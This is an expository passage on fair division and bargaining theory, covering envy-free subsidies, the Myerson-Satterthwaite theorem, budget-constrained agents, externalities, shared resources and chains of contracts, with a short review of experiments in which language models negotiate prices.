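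This procedure keeps the subsidy small partly because it does not maximise total value. Suppose agent 1 values each of 100 items at 1 dollar and agent 2 values each at 0.50. The procedure gives them 50 items each, with no envy or subsidy, for a total value of 75. Giving everything to agent 1 raises the total to 100, but agent 2 needs 50 dollars to avoid envy. If the agents insist on the largest total, the subsidy needed can grow with the number of items.

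Payments can remove envy without outside money. Bredereck, Deltl and colleagues (2026) note in *Envy-free Allocations with Individual Payments* that only the differences between subsidies matter, so one can subtract the average from everyone's subsidy, which makes the payments sum to zero. If ten agents each value a single item at a dollar, the nine without it each get a dollar from outside, an average of 90 cents across all ten. After subtracting the average, the holder pays 90 cents and the other nine receive 10 cents each. Everyone's utility falls by 90 cents, and nobody envies anyone in either case. Aziz describes the reverse step, in which an outside sponsor adds the largest payment to everyone's account so that nobody has to pay.

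With a subsidy, therefore, no agent has to pay, and the agents end up richer as a group. In the one-resource example, agent 2 gets the resource and the sponsor must give agent 1 at least 4 to prevent envy. Without a sponsor, agent 2 pays 2 to agent 1, the lowest envy-free price. Subsidising every deal can cause endless trading, but this subsidy doesn't, because the sponsor pays only once, for a final division.

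Without a sponsor, agents must fund the payments themselves. Bredereck and colleagues show that, for $n$ agents with additive valuations, an envy-free division always exists if each agent can pay $1 - 1/n$ times the value of its favourite item. With smaller budgets, such a division may not exist.

In *Optimal Subsidy Bounds for Goods and Chores*, Lu, Mackenzie and Suzuki (2026) proved that a dollar each is still enough when agents like some items and dislike others, even if they disagree about which, as with cooking in a shared household. *Online Fair Division With Subsidy* (2025) covers items that arrive one at a time and must be allocated immediately. If all agents have the same valuation and extra items never lower it, giving each new item to the agent whose bundle is worth the least keeps the total subsidy to at most $n-1$ dollars. Each agent's bundle was worth the least when it received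 its last item, so it can't be more than a dollar ahead of anyone. With identical valuations, the steps of an envy chain add up to the difference in value between the bundles at its two ends, so no chain weighs more than a dollar.

When items can complement or duplicate each other, the known bounds are much higher. Brustle and colleagues showed that $2(n-1)$ dollars per agent are enough if extra items never lower an agent's value. Later work reduced the total to $(n^2 - n - 1)/2$ dollars, and a 2025 result went lower for some group sizes, those that are a power of a prime number. Dupré la Tour and Suzuki (2026), in *Subquadratic Subsidies for Nonnegative or Nonpositive Valuations*, removed this restriction. Their total is at most

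$$5\sqrt{2}\,(n-1)^{3/2}\sqrt{\log(4n)}$$

dollars, which grows more slowly than $n^2$. Because of the constants, it is lower than the earlier bound only for groups of about 1,800 agents or more. With 10,000 agents, it is about 23 million dollars instead of 50 million. The proof shows that a suitable division exists but doesn't provide an efficient way to find it.

These are all worst cases. *Asymptotic Subsidies for Envy-Free Allocation* (Wu, 2026) studies very large groups with additive values drawn at random, and finds that the subsidy depends mainly on whether the items divide evenly among the agents. Earlier work showed that if the number of items is an exact multiple of the number of agents, and at least twice as large, the agents almost certainly need no money. Otherwise the smallest possible subsidy is close to one dollar for each agent that would miss out in the last round if items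 were handed out one per agent per round. A thousand agents would probably need nothing for 2,000 items, but around 900 dollars for 2,100. The likely reason is that in a large group almost everyone can have items they value at close to a dollar, so agents with one item fewer than the others need about a dollar each in compensation.

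## Bargaining when values are private

A payment rule divides the surplus according to what each participant gains or loses, but only the participants know those amounts, so an agent can pay less by understating its gain. In the road haulage example, one dispatch centre saves 90 by dropping a delivery and another can take it on for 60, so the price is 75 if they split the gain equally. If the first centre claims to save only 70, the price falls to 65 and it keeps an extra 10. But if it claims to save only 55, the other centre won't bid, and they miss a contract that would have cut total costs by 30.

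Endriss and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that such bluffing never blocks a beneficial deal. Sandholm defends the use of myopic agents on the grounds that they lack the computing power to look further ahead. This doesn't solve the problem, because it explains which offers an agent accepts but not which offers it makes. Even an agent that considers only the present deal has a reason to hold out for a better price.

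### How bluffing destroys a good deal

The economists Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied a way to set a price in which the buyer and the seller each write down a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, the sale goes ahead at the average of the two. Otherwise the seller keeps the resource.

Suppose agent 1 owns a resource it values at 4 and agent 2 values it at 7. Each agent knows only that the other's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 16. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, report a pair of strategies that are best replies to each other. When these strategies are adjusted to this range, a seller with value $v_1$ asks for $\frac{2}{3}v_1 + 4$, and a buyer with value $v_2$ offers $\frac{2}{3}v_2 + \frac{4}{3}$.

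Agent 1 asks for 6.67 and agent 2 offers 6, so there is no sale. Both would have gained from a sale at either price. Total welfare stays at 4 instead of rising to 7.

Both agents are acting sensibly. The buyer's offer is equally likely to be anywhere from 1.33 to 12. If agent 1 raises its asking price from 6.67 by one cent, it gets half a cent more from every offer between there and 12, a range of 5.33. But if the offer falls between the old and new asking prices, agent 1 loses a sale that would have earned it 2.67. At 6.67, the expected gain and loss are equal. If agent 1 instead asked for its true value of 4, it could ask for slightly more and risk losing only sales that would have earned it almost nothing.

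### The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem

It's natural to look for a better procedure, perhaps with more rounds or a mediator. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no procedure solves the problem completely. Their setting has one seller, who owns an object, and one buyer. Each knows its own value and how likely the other's possible values are. The two values are independent, every value within each trader's range is possible, and the ranges overlap. As in the theory of deals, both traders have quasi-linear utility. They would like a procedure that meets four aims:

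- Efficiency: the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does.
- Payments that sum to zero: the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays.
- Voluntary participation: a trader that knows its own value never expects to lose by taking part.
- Honesty: a trader does best by reporting its true value if it expects the other to do the same.

The theorem is that no procedure meets all four. Although honesty is one of the requirements, the result applies to every way of bargaining, including those in which traders bluff. Suppose some form of haggling met the other three requirements when both traders bluffed in a particular way. A mediator could then ask them for their true values in confidence and do the same bluffing for them. A trader with a reason to lie to this mediator would also have had a reason to bluff differently in the original haggling. Economists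 call this the revelation principle.

The proof is short if both values are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Under efficient trade, a buyer with value $v$ gets the object with probability $v$, the chance that the seller's value is lower. A buyer with a slightly higher value, $v + d$, could pretend that its value is $v$. It would then have the same chance of getting the object and pay the same on average, but the object would be worth $d$ more to it. For honesty to be its best choice, it must therefore expect to gain at least $vd$ more than the buyer with value $v$.

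The same argument in the other direction shows that the difference is at most $(v+d)d$. As the buyer's value rises from 0, its expected gain must then grow at rate $v$:

$$U_2(v) = U_2(0) + \frac{v^2}{2}$$

Averaged over all values, the buyer's expected gain is $U_2(0) + \frac{1}{6}$. A seller with value $v$ sells with probability $1-v$, so its expected gain must be $U_1(1) + \frac{(1-v)^2}{2}$, which averages $U_1(1) + \frac{1}{6}$. Voluntary participation means that $U_2(0)$ and $U_1(1)$ can't be negative, so the two traders together need an average gain of at least 1/3.

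Efficient trade creates only half of that. The buyer's value is higher than the seller's half of the time, and by 1/3 on average when it is, so the average gain from trade is 1/6. The other 1/6 has to come from outside the trade.

For other distributions, Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the smallest sufficient subsidy is

$$\int \left[1 - F_2(t)\right] F_1(t)\, dt$$

where $t$ runs from the buyer's lowest possible value to the seller's highest. $F_1(t)$ is the probability that the seller's value is below $t$, and $1 - F_2(t)$ is the probability that the buyer's is above it. If the two values have the same range, this integral equals the average gain from trade, so the subsidy has to be as large as everything that trade creates.

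Efficient trade can be possible without a subsidy when the theorem's conditions don't hold. If the seller's value is always below 5 and the buyer's always above 5, they can trade at 5. Myerson and Satterthwaite also give an example in which the seller's value is equally likely to be 1 or 4 and the buyer's is equally likely to be 0 or 3. Only a seller with value 1 and a buyer with value 3 can gain from trade, and at a fixed price of 2 only that pair trades. But if every value from 1 to 4 for the seller and from 0 to 3 for the buyer has even a tiny chance of occurring, efficient trade is again impossible without a subsidy.

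### The best that two traders can do alone

In the uniform case, Myerson and Satterthwaite show that without a subsidy the deals that go ahead must have an average surplus of at least 1/2, whatever the bargaining procedure. Under efficient trade the average is only 1/3. The traders can raise it by giving up the deals with the smallest surplus. If they trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $g$, the average surplus of a deal is

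$$g + \frac{1-g}{3}$$

which reaches 1/2 when $g = 1/4$. They then trade with probability 9/32, so the average gain is 9/64, about 84% of the 1/6 that efficient trade would give. They miss seven out of every sixteen beneficial deals, but these are the least valuable ones.

The strategies in the split-the-difference game lead to this outcome. With values from 0 to 16, the smallest surplus that allows a sale is 4, so agents 1 and 2, with a surplus of 3, couldn't agree. No other bargaining procedure would do better on average for values like these. But the game can also end with no trade, because if sellers always ask for 16 and buyers always offer 0, neither side can gain by changing its own price.

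A simple fixed price does almost as well. If the traders agree to trade at 1/2 whenever both want to, they trade when the seller's value is below 1/2 and the buyer's is above it. This happens a quarter of the time, and the average surplus when they trade is 1/2, so the average gain overall is 1/8, or 75% of the maximum. Neither trader gains by bluffing, because the price doesn't depend on what they report.

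Private information therefore works here like a fee of 1/4 on every deal, except that nobody collects it. A profit-maximising broker who controls the trade would restrict it even more. In the uniform case, the broker would offer the seller 1/2 less than the buyer's value and charge the buyer 1/2 more than the seller's value, so a sale happens only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/2. The average gain from trade falls to 1/12, half of the maximum, and the broker keeps half of that.

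### Giving up one of the four aims

If outside money is available, the traders can meet the other three aims by using Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments, which charge each agent for the loss its presence causes the others. In a sale, the buyer pays the seller's value and the seller receives the buyer's value. If the seller, agent 1, has a value of 4 and the buyer, agent 2, has a value of 7, agent 2 pays 4 and agent 1 receives 7, so an outsider has to add 3.

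A trader's report affects whether the sale happens but not the trader's own price. If agent 1 claims a value of 5, it still receives 7, and if it claims 8, it loses a profitable sale. Honesty is therefore the best choice whatever the other trader does. But each trader gains the whole surplus of 3, so an outsider has to contribute another 3. In the uniform case this costs 1/6 on average, the smallest subsidy the theorem allows. Myerson and Satterthwaite credit William Vickrey with an earlier result that no procedure can guarantee efficient outcomes without outside money if honesty has to be best whatever the others do.

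If nobody owns the resource yet, the same payments raise money instead. The agent with the highest value gets the resource and pays the second-highest value, which is what the others lose because it takes part. The agents can't split this money equally, because a losing agent could then raise its refund by overstating its value. But most of the money can go back to them if no agent's refund depends on the value it reports.

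Suppose ten agents have values of 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1. The winner pays 9, and each agent then receives a tenth of the second-highest value among the other nine. The two agents with the highest values receive 0.80 each and the other eight receive 0.90 each. This adds up to 8.80, so only 0.20 has to leave the group. With $n$ agents, the remainder is $2/n$ times the difference between the second-highest and third-highest values, so it becomes very small in large groups. But with two agents, this method returns nothing.

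The economists Kenneth Arrow, and Claude d'Aspremont with Louis-André Gérard-Varet, found a way to make payments sum to exactly zero. In their expected-externality mechanism, an agent pays for the average effect of its report on the others, given what they might report, and the payment goes to them. In the uniform case one version has the buyer pay the seller

$$\frac{1}{4} + \frac{v_2^2 - v_1^2}{2}$$

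whether or not the object changes hands. A buyer that reports $r$ gets the object with probability $r$ if the seller is honest. Its expected gain is then $v_2 r - \frac{r^2}{2} - \frac{1}{12}$, which is largest when $r = v_2$, so it reports its true value.

However, some traders expect to lose. A buyer with value $v$ gains $\frac{v^2}{2} - \frac{1}{12}$ on average, which is negative if $v$ is below about 0.41. A buyer with value 0 and a seller with value 1 each expect to lose 1/12, and the two losses add up to the 1/6 that an outsider would otherwise have to pay. Before the traders know their values, each expects to gain 1/12. Two companies might therefore sign such an agreement in advance for all their future business, but one of them may want to leave after they learn their values.

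| Procedure | Efficient | Payments sum to zero | Participation voluntary | Honesty is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments for a sale | yes | no | yes | yes, whatever the other does |
| Expected-externality payments | yes | yes | no | yes, if the other is honest |
| Best procedure without a subsidy | no | yes | yes | yes, if the other is honest |
| Equal split of the reported surplus | only if both are honest | yes | yes | no |

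The theory of deals, in the last row, reaches the largest total because it assumes that no agent misses a beneficial deal by bluffing.

### Why initial ownership can affect the total

In Myerson and Satterthwaite's setting, one trader owns the whole object. Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987), in *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, studied objects that several people own together, such as a divorcing couple's house or a farm inherited by siblings. They assume that the partners' values are independent and come from the same distribution. Some procedure always meets all four aims if the partners have equal shares, but none does if one of them owns everything, however many potential buyers there are.

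A sole owner knows it can only sell, so it gains by overstating its value, and a buyer gains by understating its own. A half owner doesn't know yet whether it will buy or sell. If it overstates its value, it may sell at a better price, but it may also end up buying the other half for too much. It therefore needs less of a reward for reporting its value honestly.

With two partners and uniform values, the earlier argument shows exactly how unequal the shares can be. A partner with value $v$ should get the whole asset with probability $v$, so honesty requires that partner $i$ has an expected utility of $c_i + \frac{v^2}{2}$ for some constant $c_i$. If it refuses to trade, it keeps its share $r_i$, which it values at $r_i v$. The difference

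$$c_i + \frac{v^2}{2} - r_i v$$

is smallest when $v = r_i$, where it equals $c_i - \frac{r_i^2}{2}$. Partner $i$ will therefore take part at every possible value only if $c_i$ is at least $\frac{r_i^2}{2}$. The higher of the two values is 2/3 on average. Each partner's $\frac{v^2}{2}$ has an average of 1/6, which leaves 1/3 for the two constants. So efficient trade requires

$$r_1^2 + r_2^2 \le \frac{2}{3}$$

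and Cramton and colleagues prove that this is also sufficient. Equal shares give 1/2, and the condition holds as long as neither partner owns more than about 79%. A sole owner gives 1. The two constants would then have to add up to at least 1/2 instead of 1/3, which leaves the same gap of 1/6 as before. With more partners the largest share can be higher still, at 82% for 20 partners and 88% for 200.

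They also give a bidding game that achieves efficient trade whenever it is possible. With two equal partners, the higher bidder gets the whole asset and pays the other the difference between the two bids. If values are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, each partner's best bid is half the square of their value for the whole asset. Partners with values of 0.8 and 0.4 bid 0.32 and 0.08, so the winner pays 0.24 for the other's half. Both gain, because that half is worth 0.40 to the winner and 0.20 to the other partner. If the shares are unequal, the partners first make payments that compensate the larger owner.

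Participation is voluntary only in that each partner expects to gain before it learns the other's bid. A partner can still end up worse off: if the two value the whole resource at 0.5 and 0.4, the one with the lower value gets 0.045 for a half it valued at 0.20. The individually rational deals of the earlier theory are stricter, because no one loses from any of them.

The bidding game can also be applied to lotteries. The US Federal Communications Commission planned to allocate mobile phone network licences by lottery. Before the draw, each of the $n$ applicants has a $1/n$ chance of winning, which is like owning an equal share of the licence. Cramton and colleagues suggest that the applicants agree in advance to use the bidding game, because after the draw the licence has a single owner and efficient resale is no longer possible. The same reasoning applies to two agents who toss a coin for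 a resource and can make a deal before or after it lands.

When values are private, the initial allocation can affect total welfare as well as how it is divided, and the Coase theorem fails. A designer who cares only about the total has a reason to spread ownership at the start, unless it's already clear who values the resource most. Having more traders also helps to increase the total. Cramton and colleagues cite a calculation for uniform values in which six buyers and six sellers, each trading one unit, achieve 99.31% of the possible gains.

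The impossibility result also depends on quasi-linear utility. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, instead assume that people want the object more when they are richer. Efficient trade between two people is then possible if their utility doesn't depend too strongly on their private information.

### Language models that bargain for money

Recent experiments with language models test how often automated negotiators miss good deals. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) had five models bargain over products from Craigslist and Amazon in 15,000 negotiations. Neither side knew the other's limit. When a mutually beneficial price existed, the models agreed in 86% to 98% of cases, depending on the model and its role. The best procedure in the uniform case allows only nine such deals in sixteen, but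 the ranges of values were different in this experiment, and the models may bluff less skilfully than the traders in the theory. When no such price existed, the models rarely accepted a loss, although one did so as a seller in 11.5% of its negotiations with the toughest buyer. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) measured the value of deals rather than their number, using 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts in which only the buyer had private information. Nine models achieved 95.4% of the possible surplus on average, but took about three rounds instead of the 1.25 that theory predicts. With a cost for each round of delay, the share fell to 66.2%. In *Used Car Salesbots?* by Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), five models played a repeated version of the split-the-difference game and reached a deal in at least 97.5% of cases, although they often misled each other about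 their limits. But the seller's range always ended where the buyer's began, so a fixed price would have worked every time. When the experimenters trained a small model to maximise its own profit as both buyer and seller, total welfare fell.

Agents in a larger market also have to find each other. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses. Some models came close to the highest possible consumer welfare when the system showed them the three best matches for each request, but did worse when they had to search for themselves. Showing a hundred search results instead of three reduced consumer welfare by 4% for one model and 65% for another. The models also tended to accept the first proposal they received, so being fast gave a business 10 to 30 times as large an advantage as being better.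 Consumer welfare counts only what customers gain after paying, so part of a fall may be money that went to businesses instead. The rest comes from orders that didn't meet customers' needs or were never placed.

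## When money is short, unequally valued, or a deal affects outsiders

Agents who know each other's valuations can still miss a good deal if the buyer doesn't have enough cash. The proof that trade maximises the sum of valuations avoids this problem by letting payment balances grow without limit. It also assumes that each agent cares only about its own bundle, and the result matters only if that sum is worth maximising.

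### Agents with limited cash

In the one-resource example, agent 1 owns a resource that it values at 4 and agent 2 values at 7. If agent 2 has only 3 in cash, it can't offer agent 1 enough to sell, and total welfare stays at 4. In a larger deal, each agent that gains will pay less than its gain and can't pay more than its cash. These agents can therefore compensate the losers only if the most they would pay in total exceeds the total losses.

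With budgets, the order of the deals matters again, even if agents can make any deal. In the running example, suppose agent 1 holds $r_1$, agent 2 holds $r_2$, and agent 2 has 6 in cash. If agent 2 buys $r_1$ straight away for 5.50, total welfare rises from 7 to 17. If agent 2 first sells $r_2$ to agent 3 for 4, it has 10 in cash but needs more than 11 to buy both resources, because agent 1 wants more than 5 and agent 3 wants more than 6. Every other deal lowers total welfare, so trade stops with the total at 11.

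Prices now affect total welfare too. If agent 2 had sold $r_2$ for 5.50, it would have 11.50 in cash, enough to pay 5.20 to agent 1 and 6.20 to agent 3.

Limited cash also removes the guarantee for agents without synergies who trade one resource at a time. Suppose agent 2 has 5 in cash and wants two paintings. Agent 1 owns the first, which is worth 4 to agent 1 and 5 to agent 2. Agent 3 owns the second, which is worth 4 to agent 3 and 10 to agent 2. Neither owner wants the other's painting. If agent 2 buys the first painting for 4.50, it can't afford the second, and trade stops at a total of 9. Buying the second painting first would have brought the total to 14. A three-way deal can still reach 14 if agent 2 returns the first painting to agent 1 and receives the second from agent 3, with agent 1 paying agent 3 3.80 and agent 2 paying agent 3 0.40.

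According to Endriss and colleagues, an agent may need just under the difference in value between its initial bundle and its bundle in the best allocation. Some sequences of deals require more. For example, an agent that buys $r_2$ for 4 and later sells it for 8 ends with no resources, but it still needs the 4 to make the purchase.

In their 2003 paper, Endriss and colleagues accept unlimited money for reallocating tasks, at least if money is just a convenient way for "friendly agents" to keep track of what they owe each other. For instance, depots of the same haulage company could settle up in their accounts. For reallocating resources, they find it questionable to assume an unlimited supply of money, which is itself a resource. Sandholm's model makes the problem worse by allowing an infinite cost for tasks that an agent can't carry out. The equivalent for resources would be an agent willing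 to pay any price for a resource, and the convergence theorem would then require agents to have unlimited funds.

They suggest treating money as a resource, such as a set of banknotes that everyone values equally. The agents could then reach the largest total if there were enough money in the system and the right agents held it. In the example that stops at 11, it makes no difference if agent 3 has 1,000 in cash, because agent 3 has no reason to give any to agent 2. A loan would help if owning both resources earned agent 2 enough money to repay it.

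### Who should own things first

When buyers are short of cash, selling a resource to the highest bidder may be a bad way to choose its first owner. Suppose a poor agent values a resource at 7 but has only 3 in cash, and a rich agent values it at 5 and has plenty. The rich agent wins any sale, so total welfare is 5, and the poor agent can't buy the resource from it afterwards. If a lottery decides instead, the poor agent wins half the time and keeps the resource, so total welfare averages 6. If the poor agent valued the resource at only 2, it would sell to the rich agent after winning, and the lottery would not reduce total welfare.

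Che and Gale (2006), in *Market versus Non-Market Assignment of Initial Ownership*, make this case for random assignment with resale, and find that schemes favouring the poor do better still. Kim and Lee (2023), in *Assigning Property Rights to Scarce Resources when Individual Wealth Levels are Observable*, likewise find that giving the resource to the poorest agent first and allowing resale is more efficient than a lottery. In the example, this brings the total to 7.

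Resale also attracts speculators. If eight agents who have no use for the resource enter the lottery, the poor agent wins only one time in ten and the rich agent ends up with the resource the rest of the time, so the average total falls to 5.20. To discourage such entrants, Che, Gale and Kim (2012), in *Assigning Resources to Budget-Constrained Agents*, combine random assignment at a discount with a cash payment to people who don't claim the good. Li (2021), in *Mechanism design with financially constrained agents and costly verification*, considers an organiser who can check people's budgets at a cost. In the best scheme, people who report low budgets receive more cash and pay less to enter the lottery, but pay a higher tax if they resell, and the organiser inspects some of them at random.

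*Efficiency Guarantees in Auctions with Budgets* (2013) changes the measure of success instead. Its "liquid welfare" counts each agent's value only up to its budget, so the total is the most that an all-knowing seller could collect. The poor agent's value of 7 then counts as 3, and selling to the rich agent becomes the best outcome. This measure may suit an auctioneer, but it hides the loss that the lottery was meant to reduce.

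### When a unit of money means more to some agents

In the lottery example, the poor agent reported a high value but couldn't pay it. Poverty can also lower the value itself, because the amount an agent is willing to pay depends on both how much it wants the resource and how much it would miss the money.

Suppose that in the one-resource example, a unit of money means twice as much to agent 1 as to agent 2. If a unit of money counts as 1 unit of wellbeing for agent 2, the resource is worth 8 to agent 1 and 7 to agent 2. The sum of valuations is still highest when agent 2 has the resource, but an ethical utilitarian, who adds up wellbeing, would rather give it to agent 1 if no money changes hands.

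| Outcome | Sum of valuations | Wellbeing of agent 1 | Wellbeing of agent 2 | Sum of wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 has the resource | 4 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Agent 2 has it and pays nothing | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Agent 2 has it and pays 4 | 7 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Agent 2 has it and pays 5.50 | 7 | 11 | 1.50 | 12.50 |

A voluntary sale still benefits both agents. Each compares the resource with the price in its own terms, so a deal is acceptable in the same cases as before. But trade no longer maximises total wellbeing from every starting point. If agent 2 owns the resource first, no sale happens, because agent 1 won't pay more than 4. The sum of valuations is then at its maximum, but total wellbeing is 7, and it would be 8 if agent 1 had the resource.

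Economists disagree about how much this matters. Those who defend willingness to pay can point to the third row: if agent 2 owns the resource and society wants to help agent 1, a payment of 4 does agent 1 as much good as the resource would, and leaves agent 2 with 3 instead of nothing. On this view, it is better to allocate resources by willingness to pay and help the poor with cash. Critics answer that often nobody pays the cash, as the Kaldor-Hicks test allows, and the outcome is then the second row. Taxes that raise the cash also prevent some useful trades.

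Others would give poor people's valuations a higher weight. To make trade follow such weights, a bank could adjust each payment. If $w_i$ is the weight of agent $i$, the payments would have to satisfy

$$\sum_i w_i\, p(i) = 0$$

The proof of the lemma then works as before, so a deal is acceptable exactly when it raises the weighted sum. With a weight of 2 for agent 1, agent 1 could buy the resource by paying 3.80, which the bank would double to 7.60 for agent 2. However, the same rule would block a sale in the other direction. Agent 2 would pay less than 7 and the bank would pass on only half, so agent 1 would refuse. Without the bank, agent 1 could have sold for 5.50 and been better off than with the resource. Choosing the weights also brings back Hicks's doubts about comparing different people's satisfaction.

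An agent may not have a single value for a resource. Someone with little money may be able to pay only 3 for a medicine but, if they already own it, refuse to sell it for less than 8. If a richer person values it at 5, whoever has the medicine first will keep it. The poorer person's utility is not quasi-linear, so the lemma no longer applies.

These objections carry less weight for software agents that trade on behalf of companies. A unit of profit has the same value in every company's accounts, so the sum of valuations is the total profit, which Endriss and colleagues consider a suitable measure for internet traders. This argument is weaker if the same software allocates hospital appointments or water among households with very different incomes.

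### Losses to people outside the deal

Suppose the resource is a drum kit, and agent 3 lives next door to agent 2. Agents 1 and 2 together gain 3 from the sale, but agent 3 would pay 5 to avoid the noise, so total welfare falls by 2. The sale still goes ahead, because the traders don't need the consent of an agent whose bundle doesn't change. The lemma also fails in the other direction. If agent 2 values the kit at only 3, but agent 3 likes drumming and would pay 5 to hear it, the sale would raise total welfare by 4. The two traders would together lose 1, so they need agent 3 to contribute.

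Trade may not even end. For example, three neighbours might each value the same noisy machine at 4. Agent 2 loses 5 when agent 1 has it, agent 3 loses 5 when agent 2 has it, and agent 1 loses 5 when agent 3 has it. If agent 1 has the machine, agent 2 can buy it for 6. Agent 1 gains 2 from the sale, and agent 2 gains 3 because its value rises from −5 to 4. Agent 3 now suffers from the noise and buys the machine from agent 2 on the same terms, and then agent 1 buys it back. Both parties gain from each deal, but total welfare stays at −1 and the cycle can repeat forever.

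The lemma holds again if every affected agent has to consent. Agent 3 would then demand more than 5 to accept the drum kit, and the traders can't afford that. The neighbours with the machine would stop trading, because no sale raises the total. But a deal between two agents may then need everyone else's agreement.

Describing what agents want also becomes much harder. With three agents and twenty resources, there are about a million possible bundles but almost 3.5 billion allocations, and an agent may rank every allocation differently. Dunne (2004), in *Context Dependence in Multiagent Resource Allocation*, uses the example of bridge, where the strength of a hand depends on how the other three players hold the remaining cards. Dunne also studies when one group can obstruct another by acquiring a set of resources that guarantees its own members their favourite outcomes and denies every member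 of the rival group theirs, however the remaining resources are divided. Deciding whether a group can do this is probably even harder than the NP-complete problems elsewhere in the theory.

### Shared resources that get crowded

Some effects on others have a simpler form. Roads and supercomputers can have many users at once, but each new user slows down the rest. Airiau and Endriss, in *Multiagent Resource Allocation with Sharable Items*, extend negotiation with payments to such resources. An agent's utility, before payments, is

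$$u_i = v_i(B_i) - \sum_{r \in B_i} d_{i,r}(k_r)$$

where $B_i$ is the set of resources that agent $i$ uses, $k_r$ is the number of agents using $r$, and $d_{i,r}$ is the cost of the resulting delay to agent $i$.

In the main model for shared resources, the current users of a resource jointly control it, so a newcomer needs their consent and has to compensate them. An agent counts as unaffected by a deal only if its bundle and the number of users of each of its resources stay the same. With this definition, the lemma and the convergence theorem still hold, with almost the same proofs.

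In one example, agent 1 values a resource at 4 and agent 2 values it at 6. Delay reduces each user's utility by 2 if it is alone and by 5 if they share. Agent 1 starts as the only user, with a utility of 2. If agent 2 joined, it would gain 1 and agent 1 would lose 3, so no payment would make both better off. If agent 2 replaced agent 1, it would gain 4 and agent 1 would lose 2, so agent 2 could pay agent 1 any price between 2 and 4.

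If there are no synergies, deals over one resource at a time are enough to maximise total welfare, but each deal may involve many users. Airiau and Endriss also find that three very simple deals are enough if, for each resource, the delay is the same for all users and each additional user adds at least as much delay as the one before. In these deals, one agent starts using a resource, stops using it, or replaces another agent.

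The last condition fails, for example, if a resource loses most of its quality as soon as a second user arrives. Suppose three agents each value a resource at 5, and delay reduces this value by 3 for each user when two or three share it. The total is 5 with one user, 4 with two and 6 with three. Once one agent uses the resource, a second joining alone would lower the total, although both others joining together would raise it.

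Without joint control, a person who starts using a resource can lower total welfare. If two drivers each value a road at 6, and sharing it lowers that value by 4 for each of them, the second driver will join to gain 2, and the total will fall from 6 to 4. Under joint control, the second driver would have to pay the first more than 4 to join, so would stay away. Airiau and Endriss show that if there are no synergies, open access always has at least one stable state, in which nobody wants to start or stop using a resource. A stable state can still have a low total, as with the two drivers.

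### Chains of two-party contracts

The solutions so far need all the affected agents to agree. In *Contractual Chains*, Watson (2024) asks whether separate two-party contracts can achieve the same result when some of the affected agents can't contract with each other. In the model, a network determines who can communicate. Linked pairs sign private contracts, and then everyone chooses an action at the same time. A contract can only move money between its two parties, but the amount can depend on anyone's actions, including those of agents neither party is linked to.

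In one of Watson's examples, two technology firms would benefit if their suppliers developed specialised parts, but developing them is costly for the suppliers. Supplier 1 works for firm 2, and supplier 4 works for firm 3. The table lists the payoffs of supplier 1, firm 2, firm 3 and supplier 4, in that order.

| | Supplier 4 doesn't specialise | Supplier 4 specialises |
|---|---|---|
| **Supplier 1 doesn't specialise** | 4, 2, 2, 4 (total 12) | 4, 5, 2, 0 (total 11) |
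| **Supplier 1 specialises** | 0, 2, 5, 4 (total 11) | 2, 6, 6, 2 (total 16) |

If each firm can contract only with its own supplier, the total stays at 12. When supplier 4 specialises, supplier 1 and firm 2 together get 8 if supplier 1 also specialises and 9 if it doesn't. When supplier 4 doesn't specialise, they get 2 if supplier 1 specialises and 6 if it doesn't. Supplier 1 and firm 2 are therefore better off if supplier 1 doesn't specialise, whatever supplier 4 does, and the same reasoning applies to the other pair.

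A contract between the two firms creates a chain that connects all four parties, but this isn't always enough. Watson adds a third action for each supplier, which earns it 9 if the other supplier specialises. If there is only one round of offers and one of acceptances, supplier 1 can reject its contract and take the 9, because firm 3 and supplier 4 won't notice in time. To prevent this, an agreement would have to give each supplier at least 9 and each firm at least the 2 it can get without any contract. That requires 22, but there is only 16 to share.

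Watson proves that a suitable procedure exists for any connected network, as long as courts can verify everyone's actions. The procedure has $2n-2$ rounds for $n$ players. In the early rounds, pairs sign contracts, starting at the edges of the network. Each party guarantees the behaviour of everyone on its side of the network and owes a large penalty if any of them fails to do their part. In the later rounds, either party can cancel the contract for a much smaller penalty, which usually rises each round.

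If supplier 1 now refuses to sign, firm 2 expects to owe firm 3 the large penalty, so it cancels their contract. Firm 3 then cancels with supplier 4 for the same reason. Everyone gets roughly what they would without contracts, so refusing earns supplier 1 about 4 instead of 9. If each firm pays 3 to its supplier for specialising, the payoffs are 5, 3, 3 and 5, and nobody wants to start the cancellations.

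The same idea could help where negotiation on a network stalled because the agent in the middle had no use for the resource. The third agent, who values the resource at 100, could promise the middle agent 60, and the middle agent could promise the owner 50 for delivering it to the third agent.

Segal (1999), in *Contracting with Externalities*, had found that two-party contracts between one principal and many agents lead to inefficient outcomes, except when the principal can make its trade with one agent depend on messages from the others. Watson attributes the difference partly to the number of rounds, since earlier models allowed only one or two. With fewer than $n-1$ rounds, in some cases no procedure comes close to the largest total. Gomes, in *Multilateral contracting with externalities*, finds that contracts among all the affected parties don't always solve the problem either. If an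 agreement among everyone isn't itself efficient, losses can remain even when bargaining costs almost nothing.

Watson's theorem shows that an efficient outcome is possible but does not guarantee it, because the same procedure also has inefficient equilibria. The players must be able to pay the penalties and must know each other's payoffs, which the buyers and sellers who bluffed about private values did not. In the example with the suppliers' third action, Watson's general formula gives a penalty of more than 1,000 to protect an agreement that raises the total by 4. Watson notes that smaller penalties would work, but leaves open whether they would be small enough for real courts to enforce.
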